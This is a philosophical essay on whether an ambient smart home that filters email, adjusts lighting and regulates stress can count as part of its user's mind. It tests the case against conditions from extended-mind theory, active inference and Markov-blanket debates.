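Engineers and psychologists who study automation often define trust in a machine as being able to predict accurately what will happen when you use it. By this standard, a home that drafts routine emails could earn its user's trust just by drafting them well for a few months.

White and colleagues' own example makes it harder to show that a smart home meets these conditions, because the obstacles that Utto's home uses to disrupt his habits have to be partly unpredictable. They compare this to Otto letting a well-meaning friend occasionally write surprises in his notebook.

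Part of the answer is that people can trust a system to stay within limits without knowing what it will do next. White and colleagues give the example of a smart kitchen that may suggest an unfamiliar recipe but won't serve a quiche laced with arsenic. This seems right, and people trust a good teacher in the same way. But it doesn't help Otto much. If he knows that his friend made up a few of the entries in his notebook, he has a reason to check each address before setting out, so he no longer accepts entries automatically. Unexpected lighting changes do less harm, because lighting isn't meant to convey facts such as a museum's address.

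White and colleagues point out that predictability isn't enough for trust either. A home could reliably satisfy its user's passing wants, such as another hour of scrolling, in ways that undermine what the user cares about more.

White and colleagues therefore turn to a richer account of trust by the philosophers Asle Kiran and Peter-Paul Verbeek, in which to trust is to "trust oneself to technology". On this account, technology is part of human experience because it changes what it is like to be a person in the world. Trusting it means accepting those changes in oneself, and how well it performs a given task matters less. White and colleagues add that people trust an arm because it is attached to them and they can't imagine being without it, even though arms sometimes fail.

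This describes something real about long familiarity, and it would let a home that surprises its occupants count as trusted. But it makes trust too easy to establish. White and colleagues even say that one trusts an extended mind if one has no choice but to do so. An older person whose only alternative to fall sensors is a care home has no choice, and may resent the sensors every day. The condition was originally meant to separate what a person accepts from what merely surrounds them, and having no alternative to something doesn't show that a person accepts it.

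### Sensorimotor interaction

In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers observes that the 1998 paper never quite stated an official thesis. Its closest approximation was the claim that things outside a person can partly constitute that person's thinking when they play the right role in driving it. The philosopher Katalin Farkas objected that this claim is too weak to be interesting, and Chalmers agrees.

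He was persuaded by the case of Diva, a character Clark invented. Brain damage has left her unable to do division, and a silicon circuit outside her head, linked directly to her brain, restores the ability. Fred Adams, Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Rupert, among the most persistent opponents of the extended mind, readily accept that Diva's thinking extends into the circuit. If they can accept Diva and still reject Otto, the thesis as stated doesn't capture what the two sides disagree about.

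Chalmers considered limiting the thesis to existing technology, but then its truth would change with the date. His colleague Ned Block likes to say that the thesis was false in the 1990s and became true with smartphones. Chalmers instead focused on how people interact with the technology. Otto reads his notebook and writes in it, whereas Diva neither sees nor handles her circuit. He therefore revised the thesis to claim that outside things can partly constitute a mind "in virtue of the subject's sensorimotor interaction" with them. This wording also highlights what he considers the strongest objection, that perception and action are the natural boundary of the mind, so anything a person reaches only through them lies outside it. He replies that beliefs like Otto's explain behaviour much as other beliefs do, whichever side of that boundary they are on.

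An ambient smart environment seems to fail this condition by definition, since its user shouldn't have to do anything. White and colleagues think the condition is too strong, and they report that Clark and Chalmers now agree. Chalmers added it to exclude cases that are too easy to accept, but that doesn't mean only cases that meet it can count. White and colleagues keep the idea that a cognitive process need not stop where the senses and muscles meet the world. They argue that a smart home is controversial even without interaction through the senses and muscles, so there is no reason to exclude it along with Diva.

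They are right about why the clause exists. But Diva is an easy case because her circuit does exactly what a lost piece of brain used to do and feeds directly into the rest of her brain. A smart home does neither. Dropping the clause removes an objection to counting the home as part of a mind, but doesn't add any argument for doing so.

Users also interact with a smart home more than the definition suggests, since they walk past its sensors and see by its lights. Chalmers allows that unconscious or unattended perception and action might be enough to vindicate the thesis, in which case the lighting would qualify. The email that Utto's home holds back is a harder case because he never perceives it.

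### Is something never noticed transparent?

The idea of phenomenal transparency comes from two famous examples in philosophy. Martin Heidegger's skilled carpenter thinks about the table rather than the hammer. Maurice Merleau-Ponty's blind person feels the pavement at the tip of the cane rather than the cane in the hand. A beginner notices vibrations and has to work out what they mean.

Some philosophers hold that nothing outside the body can be part of a mind unless it is transparent in this way. Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*, trace this requirement through the work of Wheeler and others before rejecting it. One motive for the requirement is an old objection to the Otto example, that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark replied that Otto consults the notebook without deliberating, just as Inga consults her memory.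 Another motive is that a transparent tool seems to move the boundary between the person and the world, so that the cane is on the person's side and the pavement is on the other.

White and colleagues say smart homes could be "exemplary transparent technology", because people act through what the home does without paying attention to it. They also admit that the usual idea of transparency applies to deliberate movement, which ambient systems don't involve.

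Facchin, in *Phenomenal transparency, Cognitive extension, and Predictive processing*, defines a transparent resource as one that drops out of the user's awareness and becomes a means of attending to something else. A blind person's cane does both. The foundations of a house go unnoticed too, but nobody perceives the street through them. Similarly, Naeem argues in *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition* that transparency depends on how a person uses a resource, so a lack of awareness isn't enough.

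An email filter can be transparent to one person and not to another. Suppose Utto knows that his home lets urgent messages through, and over the months he has come to treat a quiet inbox as meaning that nothing needs him. He then learns about the world through the filter without thinking about it, much as the blind person learns about the pavement. A guest whose messages the home also delays, and who has never heard of the filter, learns nothing through it and just gets less email. Neither of them notices the filter working, so going unnoticed can't be what makes it transparent.

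Critics also have good arguments that transparency is not needed at all. Facchin argues from parity that if something inside the head can be an object of attention and still be part of the mind, the same should hold for something outside it. People using neurofeedback equipment can watch activity in their own brains on a screen and try to change it, and nobody concludes that their brains are not part of their minds. Tetris players also look closely at the falling shapes, and people multiplying 398 by 72 on paper look at the numerals, yet both are standard examples of extended thinking. Transparency is not sufficient either, since a hammer is transparent to a carpenter without being part of anyone's thinking.

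Naeem replies that a scientist watching her own brain on a screen is still thinking with it in the ordinary, effortless way, while also thinking about it. One resource can serve several processes, and she may use it transparently in some of them and not in others. This reply works well for the brain. The reply about Tetris is weaker because it depends on players learning how a shape looks when rotated without attending to the shape, and Naeem acknowledges that this needs evidence.

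Smart and colleagues have a more basic objection. They find it odd to need facts about experience to decide what is part of a mechanism for thinking, since people can tell that a piston is part of an engine without asking what the engine feels. They also point out that researchers have proposed extended cognition in spiders and slime moulds, where no one could check for transparency. In their view, a pen that breaks in the middle of a sum stops being part of the calculation because it no longer writes, and the writer suddenly notices the pen for the same reason.

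That argument is persuasive. It means that being noticeable doesn't disqualify a home, but also that transparency, which looked like the home's best qualification, no longer counts in its favor. Even philosophers who think transparency is necessary don't generally claim that it is sufficient.

### Fast two-way coupling

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh, whose Tetris experiments helped to start the debate, set stricter conditions in 2019. As White and colleagues report them, a person and a thing must influence each other quickly and at the same time, the thing must be transparent, and the arrangement must have a bodily component. His example is someone working out an idea on paper, where each phrase changes the thought and the new thought changes the next phrase. Requiring this mutual influence helps guard against cognitive bloat, since a library doesn't respond to its reader's thoughts.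 Kirsh accepts extended cognition in principle, but his conditions are so strict that he doesn't count Otto as a case of it.

White and colleagues see no reason why a smart home couldn't meet the requirement. For example, lighting that follows someone's heartbeat, and so changes it, would be in a fast loop with that person. They add that the more a home has learned about its user, the faster it can respond.

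However, a home can act quickly without its user being able to influence it quickly. As its predictions improve, the user corrects it less and so has less immediate effect on what it does. The home and its user may well influence each other over months, but Kirsh's condition is about the present moment. Heating responds too slowly to meet that condition in any case.

Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, distinguishes machines that normally operate independently of a human user, such as self-driving cars, from others, such as many phone applications. Most of what Utto's home does looks more like what the car does. The home may do this work for Utto, and even because of him, but he doesn't take part in it as he does when he uses pen and paper.

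### Four devices compared

The table applies these conditions to Otto's notebook and to three devices that a smart home might contain: a kitchen wall display that shows reminders the user has typed, a thermostat that follows a schedule it has learned, and an email filter that has learned which messages to hold back.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Wall display of reminders | Learned thermostat | Email filter |
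|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Yes, he carries it everywhere | Only in the kitchen | Always on, but only at home | Yes, if it works wherever the user reads email |
| Automatic endorsement | Yes | Yes, if the user acts without checking | Unclear, as the user feels warmth but reads no claim | Not for held messages, which the user never sees |
| Past endorsement | Yes, he wrote every entry | Yes, for reminders the user typed | Of single settings, not of the learned pattern | At most of filtering in general |
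| Sensorimotor interaction | Yes, he reads and writes | Yes, the user reads and types | Some, through the dial and the warmth | With messages that arrive, not with those held back |
| Phenomenal transparency | Plausibly, with practice | Plausibly, with practice | Unnoticed, but not a means of attending to anything | Only if the user relies on silence as information |
| Fast two-way coupling | Doubtful | No | No | No, it acts quickly but learns slowly |

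Some entries in the table are debatable. For example, a user who checks the held messages every evening has more contact with the filter than the table shows, and can correct the filter's mistakes.

The wall display comes closest to the notebook, and a copy on the user's phone would remove its main weakness. It is also the least ambient of the three household devices because someone has to read it, so the conditions favour exactly what designers of ambient environments try to remove. A defender of the extended home can take this as a sign that the conditions are out of date, as White and colleagues more or less do. But most of the conditions were there to exclude things that affect people without belonging to them, and a filter that nobody has thought about for a year could easily be one of those things.

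Clark and Chalmers thought that "belief" applies less and less well as these features drop away, and that cases in between may have no definite answer. White and colleagues likewise call the overall picture for smart homes "somewhat unclear", and say that levels of trust and glue will vary between systems and users, and over time.

### Which function does the home extend?

Otto's notebook stores facts that he would otherwise have to remember, so anyone applying the parity principle knows which function to imagine in his head. A smart home, by contrast, may adjust the light, delay a message and move a meeting in the same minute. White and colleagues describe the result as a general and constant mediation between user and world, and they accept that this makes it hard to say which functions the home extends.

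Every condition above depends on naming the function being assessed. Whether information is available when needed depends on what it is needed for, and endorsement requires something to endorse. Without a named function, a home could pass one condition with its lighting and another with its email filter, even if no single part of it passed them all.

The obvious remedy is to consider the services one at a time, as the table does. The filter might then count as part of Utto's attention, and the reordering of tasks as part of his planning. This gives clearer answers, though it may leave out what is distinctive about a home in which one model guides everything. White and colleagues resist dividing the home up this way. They point out that the 1998 paper argued for accepting more kinds of material as the basis of mental life and wasn't limited to neat functions, and they propose a single overall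 function drawn from active inference. Until that proposal has its own defence, the claim that the home is part of Utto's mind is too vague to test, unlike the claim that the filter is part of his attention.

### A proposal to measure it

Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, tries to replace such arguments with measurements. Zhao claims that an AI system that starts as a model of someone's thinking can gradually become part of that thinking, and that it has done so when three criteria are all met.

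One criterion is mutual adaptation. The system must have learned how this particular person decides, and not only how people in general do. The person must have adapted to this particular system, so that taking it away hurts their performance more than switching to an equivalent tool would. Each must depend on the other over a sustained period, for which Zhao proposes a minimum of six months. In symbols:

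$$I(H_t; A_t) > \tau$$

Here Hₜ is the state of the person's thinking at time t, Aₜ is the state of the AI system, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The condition is met when I exceeds a threshold τ.

Suppose someone prefers to do difficult work in the morning on half of all days and in the afternoon on the other half, and their home plans for mornings and afternoons equally often. If the plans are unrelated to the preferences, the mutual information between the two is zero. If they always match, it is one bit, the amount of information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If they match on 80% of days, it is about 0.28 bits. Zhao would set τ by measuring the same quantity for people who work together on a task.

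Mutual information can be high without any influence, since a thermostat and its owner's choice of sweater both follow the weather. Zhao therefore also requires causal coupling:

$$P(H_{t+1} \mid do(A_t := a')) \neq P(H_{t+1})$$

The expression do(Aₜ := a′) means that an experimenter sets the system to state a′ instead of waiting for it to get there. If this changes the probabilities of what the person thinks next, the system influences the person's thinking. The effect must also be personal, meaning that the same change would affect other people differently.

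The remaining criterion is functional equivalence. The system's outputs must be indistinguishable from the person's, it must handle new situations about as well, and its internal organisation must correspond to theirs. In Zhao's example, people predict their own scheduling decisions for the next day with 75% accuracy, with a variation of 8% between individuals, so a system would have to reach 69%. Zhao uses this criterion to exclude an ordinary thermostat, which is in a loop with its owner but can't generalise beyond a narrow range.

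Functional equivalence is an awkward test for Utto's home, because the home is supposed to find patterns in his life that he could never find, so there is no human performance to compare it with. A system looks functionally equivalent if it plans as the person would, but not if it plans far better on grounds the person doesn't have. The criterion also departs from the parity principle, which never required the outside process to resemble the inside one. Zhao classes a notebook as mere storage, and therefore as a tool, which means Otto's notebook would not count as part of his mind.

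Zhao's proposal rests on functionalism, the view that what makes a process mental is the role it plays, not what it is made of. Zhao calls this commitment non-negotiable and needs it to get from the measurements to a claim about constitution. Someone who holds the embedded view can accept every measurement, including the result of the causal test, and say that they show a strong and personal influence on thinking that still goes on in the head. Zhao answers that such a critic must name some observable property that the combined system lacks, but a critic who rejects functionalism won't accept that the property has to be observable in behaviour.

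The measurements would still be useful, partly because they could distinguish extension from loss of skill. In either case, people who rely on a system may do worse without it. Zhao's test is whether the person and the system together do at least as well as the person once did alone, including on unfamiliar problems. If the person now does worse both alone and with the system, they have lost an ability without extending their mind.

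So far there is no such evidence about homes. Zhao's examples are mostly scheduling assistants such as Reclaim.ai, writing tools such as Gmail's Smart Compose and Grammarly, and programming assistants. In one study Zhao cites, people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their stated views towards the model's, and the shift outlasted the session. Zhao acknowledges that this could be simple anchoring, and that neither this study nor the one on programmers measured all parts of the adaptation criterion together.

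The Nest changed how people controlled their heating only temporarily, which gives some reason to doubt that users would meet their half of that criterion. If a smart home's effect were equally short-lived, the home would keep adapting to its user after the user had stopped adapting to it.

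## Can a smart home extend the way a body regulates itself?

White and colleagues argue that a smart home can extend what physiologists call allostasis, in which the body prepares for needs before they arise, as when a sprinter's heart speeds up before the starting gun. Allostasis differs from homeostasis, the maintenance of steady conditions inside the body. Bich and Menatti (2025) recount in *Homeostasis and Health* that the nineteenth-century biologist Claude Bernard stressed the importance of these steady conditions. An ordinary thermostat works like homeostasis because it reacts once the room is already cold, while one that starts the heating before anyone gets home works more like allostasis.

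A racing heart and rapid breathing help someone escape a danger that passes in minutes. If the stress lasts, as Utto's does, the body stays outside its normal range, which can damage the immune, hormonal and cardiovascular systems. Researchers call the effects of staying in this state allostatic load.

White and colleagues propose that a home like Utto's would be an "extended allostatic control" system, because everything it does, from paying bills to changing the light, helps to keep him out of prolonged stress. Set out in steps, their argument runs roughly as follows:

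1. Thinking is what people do to reduce the uncertainty they can expect over the long run.
2. To do this, the brain uses whatever it estimates will work best, inside or outside the body.
3. An outside thing that it uses in this way is part of the thinking for as long as the use lasts, provided that someone or something selects and maintains it for the purpose.
4. Allostatic control is a kind of thinking, because it reduces uncertainty through planning and adaptive action.
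5. An ambient smart environment takes over part of its user's allostatic control, and it meets the proviso about selection and maintenance.
6. Such an environment can therefore be part of its user's thinking.

### Prediction error, precision and affordances

The argument relies on active inference, a theory that brains perceive and act to reduce uncertainty about what they will sense. The theory assumes that agents have an internal model of how hidden states of the world cause their sensations (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction*, 2024).

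Suppose someone in bed hears a crash downstairs. The gap between what they heard and what they expected to hear is a prediction error. To reduce it, they can revise their expectations (they might decide it was the wind) or go downstairs to get better information. If a loose shutter made the noise, they can also fix it so that it stops banging. Changing the world to make it more predictable is an example of cognitive niche construction.

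Some errors deserve more attention than others, so the brain also estimates how reliable and relevant each signal is, a process known in active inference as precision weighting. White and colleagues use the example of crossing a busy road, where the brain gives less weight to billboards and chatting tourists and more to approaching buses. In fog, it gives less weight to all visual signals, and the person may look for a safer crossing.

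The theory also concerns the future. Checking the week's weather forecast and opening an umbrella both help a person stay dry, one by providing information and the other by keeping off the rain. White and colleagues also adopt an account in which the brain tracks whether errors are shrinking faster or more slowly than expected, and people feel the result in their bodies as good or bad.

All of this affects which affordances, or opportunities for action, a person notices. A room offers far more of them than anyone could take up, and philosophers call the few that stand out at a given moment the field of affordances. A laptop and a cup of coffee may be inviting now, and the bathroom may be more inviting in an hour. (*Attuning the World*, a paper on smart environments for autistic people, also distinguishes the field from the whole landscape of affordances.) White and colleagues think a smart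 home works by shaping this field. If Utto's home moves a shopping app far from the home screen, he can still buy things, but the option no longer stands out to him.

Slowing Utto's email while he concentrates therefore resembles what his brain does when it tunes out the tourists. This is probably the best argument for counting the home as part of his mind, since everyone would call it attention if his brain did it alone. But a pedestrian who has tuned out the tourists will still turn round if one of them screams, because the sound reaches the brain. An email that the home holds back doesn't reach Utto at all, so his brain can't shift his attention to it.

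### Goals and information in one score

Active inference compares possible courses of action, or policies, by a quantity called expected free energy. Researchers often write it as the sum of a goal term and an information term:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{-E_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\log p(o)\big]}_{\text{goal term}} \; + \; \underbrace{\Big(-E_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big)\big]\Big)}_{\text{information term}}$$

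Here π is a policy, o is what the person would observe if they followed it, and s is the hidden state of the world they want to know about. Their beliefs are written as q, and E is an average over what they might observe. The function p(o) describes preferences as if they were expectations, so observations the person wants have a high probability. The goal term is therefore low when a policy is likely to bring about what they want. D_KL measures how far an observation would shift their beliefs about s, and the minus sign means a more informative policy has a lower G. The brain favours the policy with the lowest G.

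Take someone who has an appointment at either ten or eleven and starts out with no idea which, so that they have one bit of uncertainty. They can try to remember, or they can look at a display in the kitchen. If their memory is right 70% of the time, trying to remember leaves

$$-(0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.3\log_2 0.3) \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

of uncertainty. If the display is right 98% of the time, reading it leaves about 0.14 bits. Memory thus provides about 0.12 bits of information and the display about 0.86, so if everything else is equal, a brain that reduces uncertainty consults the display.

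The two options may differ in other ways, because the person has to walk to the kitchen to see the display. Suppose the walk worsens the goal term by 0.3 bits. Leaving out what the options have in common, the display then scores 0.3 − 0.86 = −0.56 and memory scores −0.12, so the display is still the better option. It remains better until the walk worsens the goal term by about 0.74 bits, which might happen for someone in bed with flu. Mozer had to set a price for discomfort before his house could weigh it against the electricity bill. In active inference, the theorist sets a similar exchange rate by choosing how improbable to make the outcomes that the person doesn't want.

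White and colleagues use active inference to solve what Clark called the recruitment puzzle. The parity principle may imply that a student and a calculator form one thinking system, but it doesn't explain why the student picked up the calculator rather than a pencil. Active inference explains that choice because the brain estimates which action will reduce uncertainty most usefully, without favouring its own resources over external ones. The same explanation applies to someone who checks a flight time on their phone, or sets an alarm as a reminder to check it.

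This adds to the older theory, but it explains why people use things, and people use many things that are not parts of their minds. A lost tourist's brain may estimate that asking a passer-by will reduce uncertainty more than studying the map would. That estimate alone is not enough to conclude that the passer-by becomes part of the tourist's mind during the conversation.

### A home that the brain never consulted

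The calculation also compares only actions that a person could take, such as looking at the kitchen display. The email filter requires no action from Utto, and if he has forgotten that it exists, his brain can't estimate how much uncertainty it would remove. Active inference therefore explains the use of the display much better than it explains the filter, which is the more ambient of the two.

A defender could point out that Utto chose the home as a whole. When he had it installed, he presumably expected a calmer and more predictable life, and his brain could have compared that policy with the alternative. This defence seems fair but limited. Choosing the home was like setting an alarm, except that an alarm does one thing and its owner knows what it will be. The defence also doesn't cover people who didn't make the choice. A child who grows up in the house may have a calmer afternoon because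 of it, even though the child's brain didn't recruit it.

Another defence is that the home reduces its occupants' uncertainty whether or not they chose it, but an example from White and colleagues suggests that this is not enough. They propose that a city could ban intrusive advertising where people need to focus, so that pedestrians' brains would have fewer distractions to tune out. This planning rule would reduce uncertainty for thousands of people who had never heard of it, yet it would be odd to call the rule, or the planning department, part of their thinking.

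One could also say that the home does the estimating itself, since it uses its own model of Utto's life to pick the interventions it predicts will help. The prediction and selection that active inference describes would then take place in Utto and his home together. I think this is the most natural reading of the proposal, but it leaves open whose preferences fill the goal term, p(o). In Utto's brain, p(o) reflects what he needs and wants, but in his home's software somebody has to write it or choose the data from which the system learns it. A vendor that wants him to keep his subscription could write it differently from a doctor.

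The difficulties that Utto's home deliberately creates raise a further problem. The theory allows for them, since a little more uncertainty now may mean much less later, but then almost any intervention fits the theory. If the home calms Utto, it has reduced his uncertainty, and if it unsettles him, it has done so to reduce his uncertainty later. The claim can't be tested without a time limit and a way to measure the result.

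### Causes, parts and processes

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have long objected that extension theorists mistake causes of thinking for parts of it. The same objection applies to the step from saying that a person uses a smart home to saying that the home is part of how their body regulates itself. White and colleagues call this the causal-constitutive objection. Alongside their fire alarm example, they use Michelangelo's *David*, which the marble constitutes but does not cause.

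Their reply draws on work by the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff. The marble and the statue are both fully present at any instant, but remembering where a museum is takes time, and the nerve cell firing that makes it up happens on a much shorter timescale. Kirchhoff calls the relation between the firing and the remembering diachronic constitution, or constitution through time. White and colleagues also quote Don Ross and James Ladyman, who argue that water isn't wet at a single instant, because its wetness arises from molecular processes that take a short while. White and colleagues conclude that thinking is more like a river than a piece of marble.

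If constitution can take time, it doesn't matter that a smart home and its user influence each other over weeks rather than in the fast loop that Kirsh demanded. But we still need a way to decide which things are parts. White and colleagues say that an alarm is only a cause of an evacuation, even though the evacuation is a process and the alarm may ring throughout it. Their view doesn't rest on mistaking the evacuation for a static object, such as a statue.

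Ross and Ladyman go further, saying that physicists don't distinguish between what constitutes water and what causes it. If the distinction has no place in the science of thinking either, Adams and Aizawa lose their objection. But the extended mind thesis loses its content too, because it depends on the same distinction. Someone who holds the embedded view could accept the whole picture of rivers and processes and ask what is left to disagree about.

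Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, also recommends thinking in terms of processes. A caterpillar that crawls and eats leaves becomes a butterfly that flies and drinks nectar, but it is still the same animal. Clark sees it as a process that passes through several forms, and he thinks human minds are similar. Adults think with pen and paper, though infants don't, and the set of tools that make up a person's mind may change from one task to the next. He doesn't claim that this settles whether something is part of a mind or only affects it. He discusses an experiment in which people with Botox in their faces were slower to read emotional sentences, and another in which a gel that increased feedback from the face had the opposite effect. One can still ask whether the facial movement is part of understanding the sentence or only an input to it. Clark says all the old arguments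 apply even if everyone agrees that the brain uses the face as evidence for its predictions.

### Do Markov blankets mark the edge of a mind?

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy thinks the mathematics behind active inference favours the opposite conclusion, that minds end at the nervous system. His argument uses Markov blankets, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. In a network of variables, the Markov blanket of one variable is a set of others. Anyone who knows their values can learn nothing more about that variable from the rest of the network.

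*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates such shielding with a burglar alarm that detects movement, whether by a burglar or by the neighbour's cat. Hearing that the cat was in the house helps someone judge whether the alarm went off only if they don't already know whether anything moved.

Hohwy holds that the signals coming in from the senses and going out to the muscles form a blanket around the brain, and that everything beyond it, including Otto's notebook, is a hidden cause that the brain can only infer. Clark replies that a living thing has blankets within blankets, around each cell, each organ and the whole body, and that the mathematics doesn't single one out as the edge of the mind. In *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein similarly argue that a blanket can enclose a spider together with its web, because the web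 extends what the spider can sense and the two work together to catch its food. They treat Otto and his notebook the same way, because without the notebook he would keep finding that the world didn't match his expectations.

Hohwy's reply matters more for homes than for notebooks. According to Clark, Hohwy grants that a person and a gun, for example, may briefly reduce prediction error together, but holds that the system that does so over the long run is most likely the ordinary biological organism. Clark answers that the organism also changes a great deal over a lifetime and that learning keeps altering its boundaries. This is a good answer for someone who has used notebooks since childhood, but it is weaker for a home that its user may leave after three years, or that its vendor may stop supporting before then.

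Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that Markov blankets can settle the matter for either side. They distinguish Pearl's blankets, which are part of a scientist's model, from what they call Friston blankets, after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which people take to be real boundaries in the world. In their view, many writers have treated the first kind as if it were the second, assuming that a boundary in a model must also exist in the world.

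They use the knee-jerk reflex to illustrate the difficulty. A patient's leg may kick because a doctor taps the tendon with a hammer or because the patient decides to move it, and both causes act through the same nerve cells in the spinal cord. A variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. In a simple network of the reflex, the blanket around the patient's own command therefore includes the hammer. The hammer then counts as part of the boundary between the patient and the world, which is hard to believe.

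Something similar happens with a radiator that both Utto and his home can turn on. In a network with only these variables, the home's decision belongs to the blanket around Utto's decision because both affect the radiator. If a neighbour watering the plants could also turn on the radiator, their decision would belong to the blanket too. Adding variables such as the valve and the wiring would change the blanket again. Bruineberg and colleagues make the general point that where a blanket lies depends partly on how much detail the modeller includes, which depends on the data and on what the model is for.

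Others disagree about how much this criticism rules out. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the danger but see a continuum between treating blankets as mere tools and treating them as real. Facchin, in *There is no "inference within a model"*, argues that neither kind of blanket is right for deciding whether the mind is inside the head. Clark's position is closer to Facchin's than one might expect, because he says that the choice of blanket depends on what someone wants to explain.

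If so, a psychologist studying how Utto plans his week may reasonably draw the boundary around him and his home, while a doctor listening to his heart draws it around his body. White and colleagues accept this. They say that there will always be a boundary relevant to a given concern, and that in an assault case, for instance, legal or moral considerations should guide where people draw it. That is sensible, but it means that a court couldn't decide the case by first finding out where Utto's mind ends, because it would have to know which considerations mattered before it could draw the boundary.

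### Rain on the window

A theory that lets the mind's boundaries shift so easily must explain why the mind doesn't include everything that affects it. White and colleagues begin their answer to this problem, known as cognitive bloat, with a visitor to a library. They say the whole library never becomes part of the visitor's mind, but a computer, then one book, then two books and a pencil may do so as the visitor uses them. This answer works for things that people pick up and put down, but a smart home affects its occupants all the time.

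Clark had considered an example of that kind in 2008. Rain beating on an office window may help a writer concentrate, but he didn't count it as part of the writer's thinking because it doesn't belong to any system "selected or maintained for the support of better cognizing" (quoted in Colombetti and Roberts, 2014, *Extending the extended mind*). He was more inclined to include the rain if engineers had designed a robot to time its problem-solving by the drops. His intuition was stronger still about a robot that had evolved to spit stored water onto a plate and time its operations by the sound.

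The spitting robot makes its own rhythm, which matters for another of Clark's conditions. As Colombetti and Roberts explain, he doesn't think mutual influence is enough to extend a mind. He compares extended thinking to a turbocharged engine, which uses its own exhaust to increase its power. Someone who works out a sum on paper likewise writes numerals and then uses them to continue. Light that follows Utto's heartbeat and slows it forms a loop of this sort, but it is less clear that the loop advances his thinking, as the numerals do for someone working out a sum.

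White and colleagues argue that the home differs from the rain because its functions are "selected and maintained" and respond to Utto's needs from moment to moment. They use "and" where Clark used "or", which makes their test stricter as worded. They don't say who has to do the selecting, although this makes a large difference.

If anyone may select and maintain the environment, the test lets in too much. A casino selects and maintains its lighting and music to influence how gamblers think and feel, and no one would want to call the casino part of the gamblers' minds. Clark's version would exclude the casino because its purpose is not to make the gamblers think better. But then the vendor's purpose decides whether Utto's home is part of his mind. Two homes with the same effects on him could differ in this respect because one vendor wanted to help him and the other wanted his data.

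If the user has to do the selecting, the casino doesn't qualify, but neither do many of the home's most distinctive functions. Utto selects his devices and perhaps a few settings, while the software selects which message to delay and which rhythm to pulse. The other occupants select even less. Leaving these functions on doesn't clearly count as maintaining them, since the evidence from thermostats suggests that people often leave things on because they haven't noticed them.

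I would require the user to keep taking part in the selection, for example by occasionally reviewing what the filter held back and adjusting it. Only some homes would meet this requirement, and it would make them less ambient. *Smart worlds and broken habits* (2024) raises a related concern, that disguised controls and unequal knowledge may make people worse at picking out affordances and judging what kind of setting they are in. If Utto can't tell that his surroundings are steering him, it is hard to see in what sense he recruited them. White and colleagues themselves recommend examining the political and economic interests behind such technology, though they leave this for later work.

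### Is regulating stress a kind of thinking?

Even a home that passed all these tests would extend its user's thinking only if allostatic control is thinking. White and colleagues say it is, because it involves adaptive planning and helps to resolve uncertainty. This is plainly true of some of what people do about stress, such as moving a difficult meeting to a better day, which takes thought.

Much of allostasis doesn't involve thinking. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, helps control body temperature and hormones, but this is no more thinking than the pupils adjusting to light. An outside device that did the same work therefore wouldn't pass the parity test. Some insulin pumps already predict a person's blood glucose and adjust the dose in advance. People call such a system an artificial pancreas, and comparing it to a pancreas rather than a mind seems right.

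White and colleagues could reply that active inference treats all of this as reducing uncertainty. But Clark points out that a single-celled organism can stay alive by responding to chemicals around it without predicting anything. If reducing uncertainty is defined broadly enough to include what this organism does, it means little more than staying alive, and almost any support for life would extend it. If it requires prediction and planning, the home's scheduling still qualifies, but coloured light and warm textures probably don't. Grouping these functions under the label "extended allostatic control" doesn't make them all cognitive.

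The most cognitive function is probably the management of attention. White and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that the brain directs attention partly to avoid bad feelings. Someone in debt who can do nothing about it for now may know that they should check their bank balance and still not look, which spares them a stress response. A smart home could extend this ability by choosing when the bank statement appears. White and colleagues add that no one wants a home that cuts people off from reality in harmful ways. The difficulty is that the stress saved tonight is easy to measure and the harm done by a missed payment may come months later. (Whether such a home panders to passing wants is a separate question about autonomy.)

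There may be another way to defend the claim, because not everything mental is cognitive. Chalmers remarked that a person might have something like an extended mood if their environment constantly nudged them towards happiness or sadness. Colombetti and Roberts develop the idea and argue that anyone who accepts extended beliefs should also accept extended emotions and moods. The philosopher Kim Sterelny had objected that a notebook can't store longings or lusts, because people feel these in their bodies. Colombetti and Roberts answer that the outside part needn't feel anything, as long as the person and the thing together play the role of an emotion or a mood.

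On that approach, Utto and his lights might together realise a calm mood, even if the lights do no thinking. *Extended Selves and Beast-Machines* argues instead that extending the embodied self is very different from extending cognition. It proposes that technology becomes part of such a self when it is anchored in the brain systems that regulate and control the body. This proposal would fit the insulin pump better than the email filter. It also suggests that White and colleagues may have found a good description of a home that helps to run a body, but not shown that the home is part of a mind.

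### What trials of single interventions have found

White and colleagues mention several techniques that a home like Utto's could use, and researchers have tested some of them separately. One is interoceptive training, which teaches people to perceive signals from inside their bodies, such as their heartbeat. White and colleagues speculate that a home could do this by making light, sound or vibration follow Utto's heart rhythm.

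Quadt, Garfinkel and colleagues tested such training in a single-centre randomised trial, reported in *Interoceptive training to target anxiety in autistic adults (ADIE)* (2021). The training aimed to reduce the mismatch between how people experience bodily signals and what their bodies are doing. According to *I'm Trying to Reach Out, I'm Trying to Find My People*, which reused data from the start of the trial, 121 autistic adults received either the training or another active therapy. Quadt and colleagues concluded that the training can reduce anxiety. A higher proportion of participants met the trial's criteria for recovery in the training group than in the comparison group, where 16% did.

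This is respectable evidence, particularly because the comparison group also received a therapy, but it supports a narrower claim than the researchers first hypothesized. ISRCTN's *Aligning Dimensions of Interoceptive Experience (ADIE) to prevent development of anxiety disorders*, the trial's entry in a public registry, lists an earlier hypothesis that the training would lower anxiety and prevent anxiety disorders. The January 2021 version mentions only lowering anxiety and the means of doing so. Autistic adults may also respond differently from someone like Utto.

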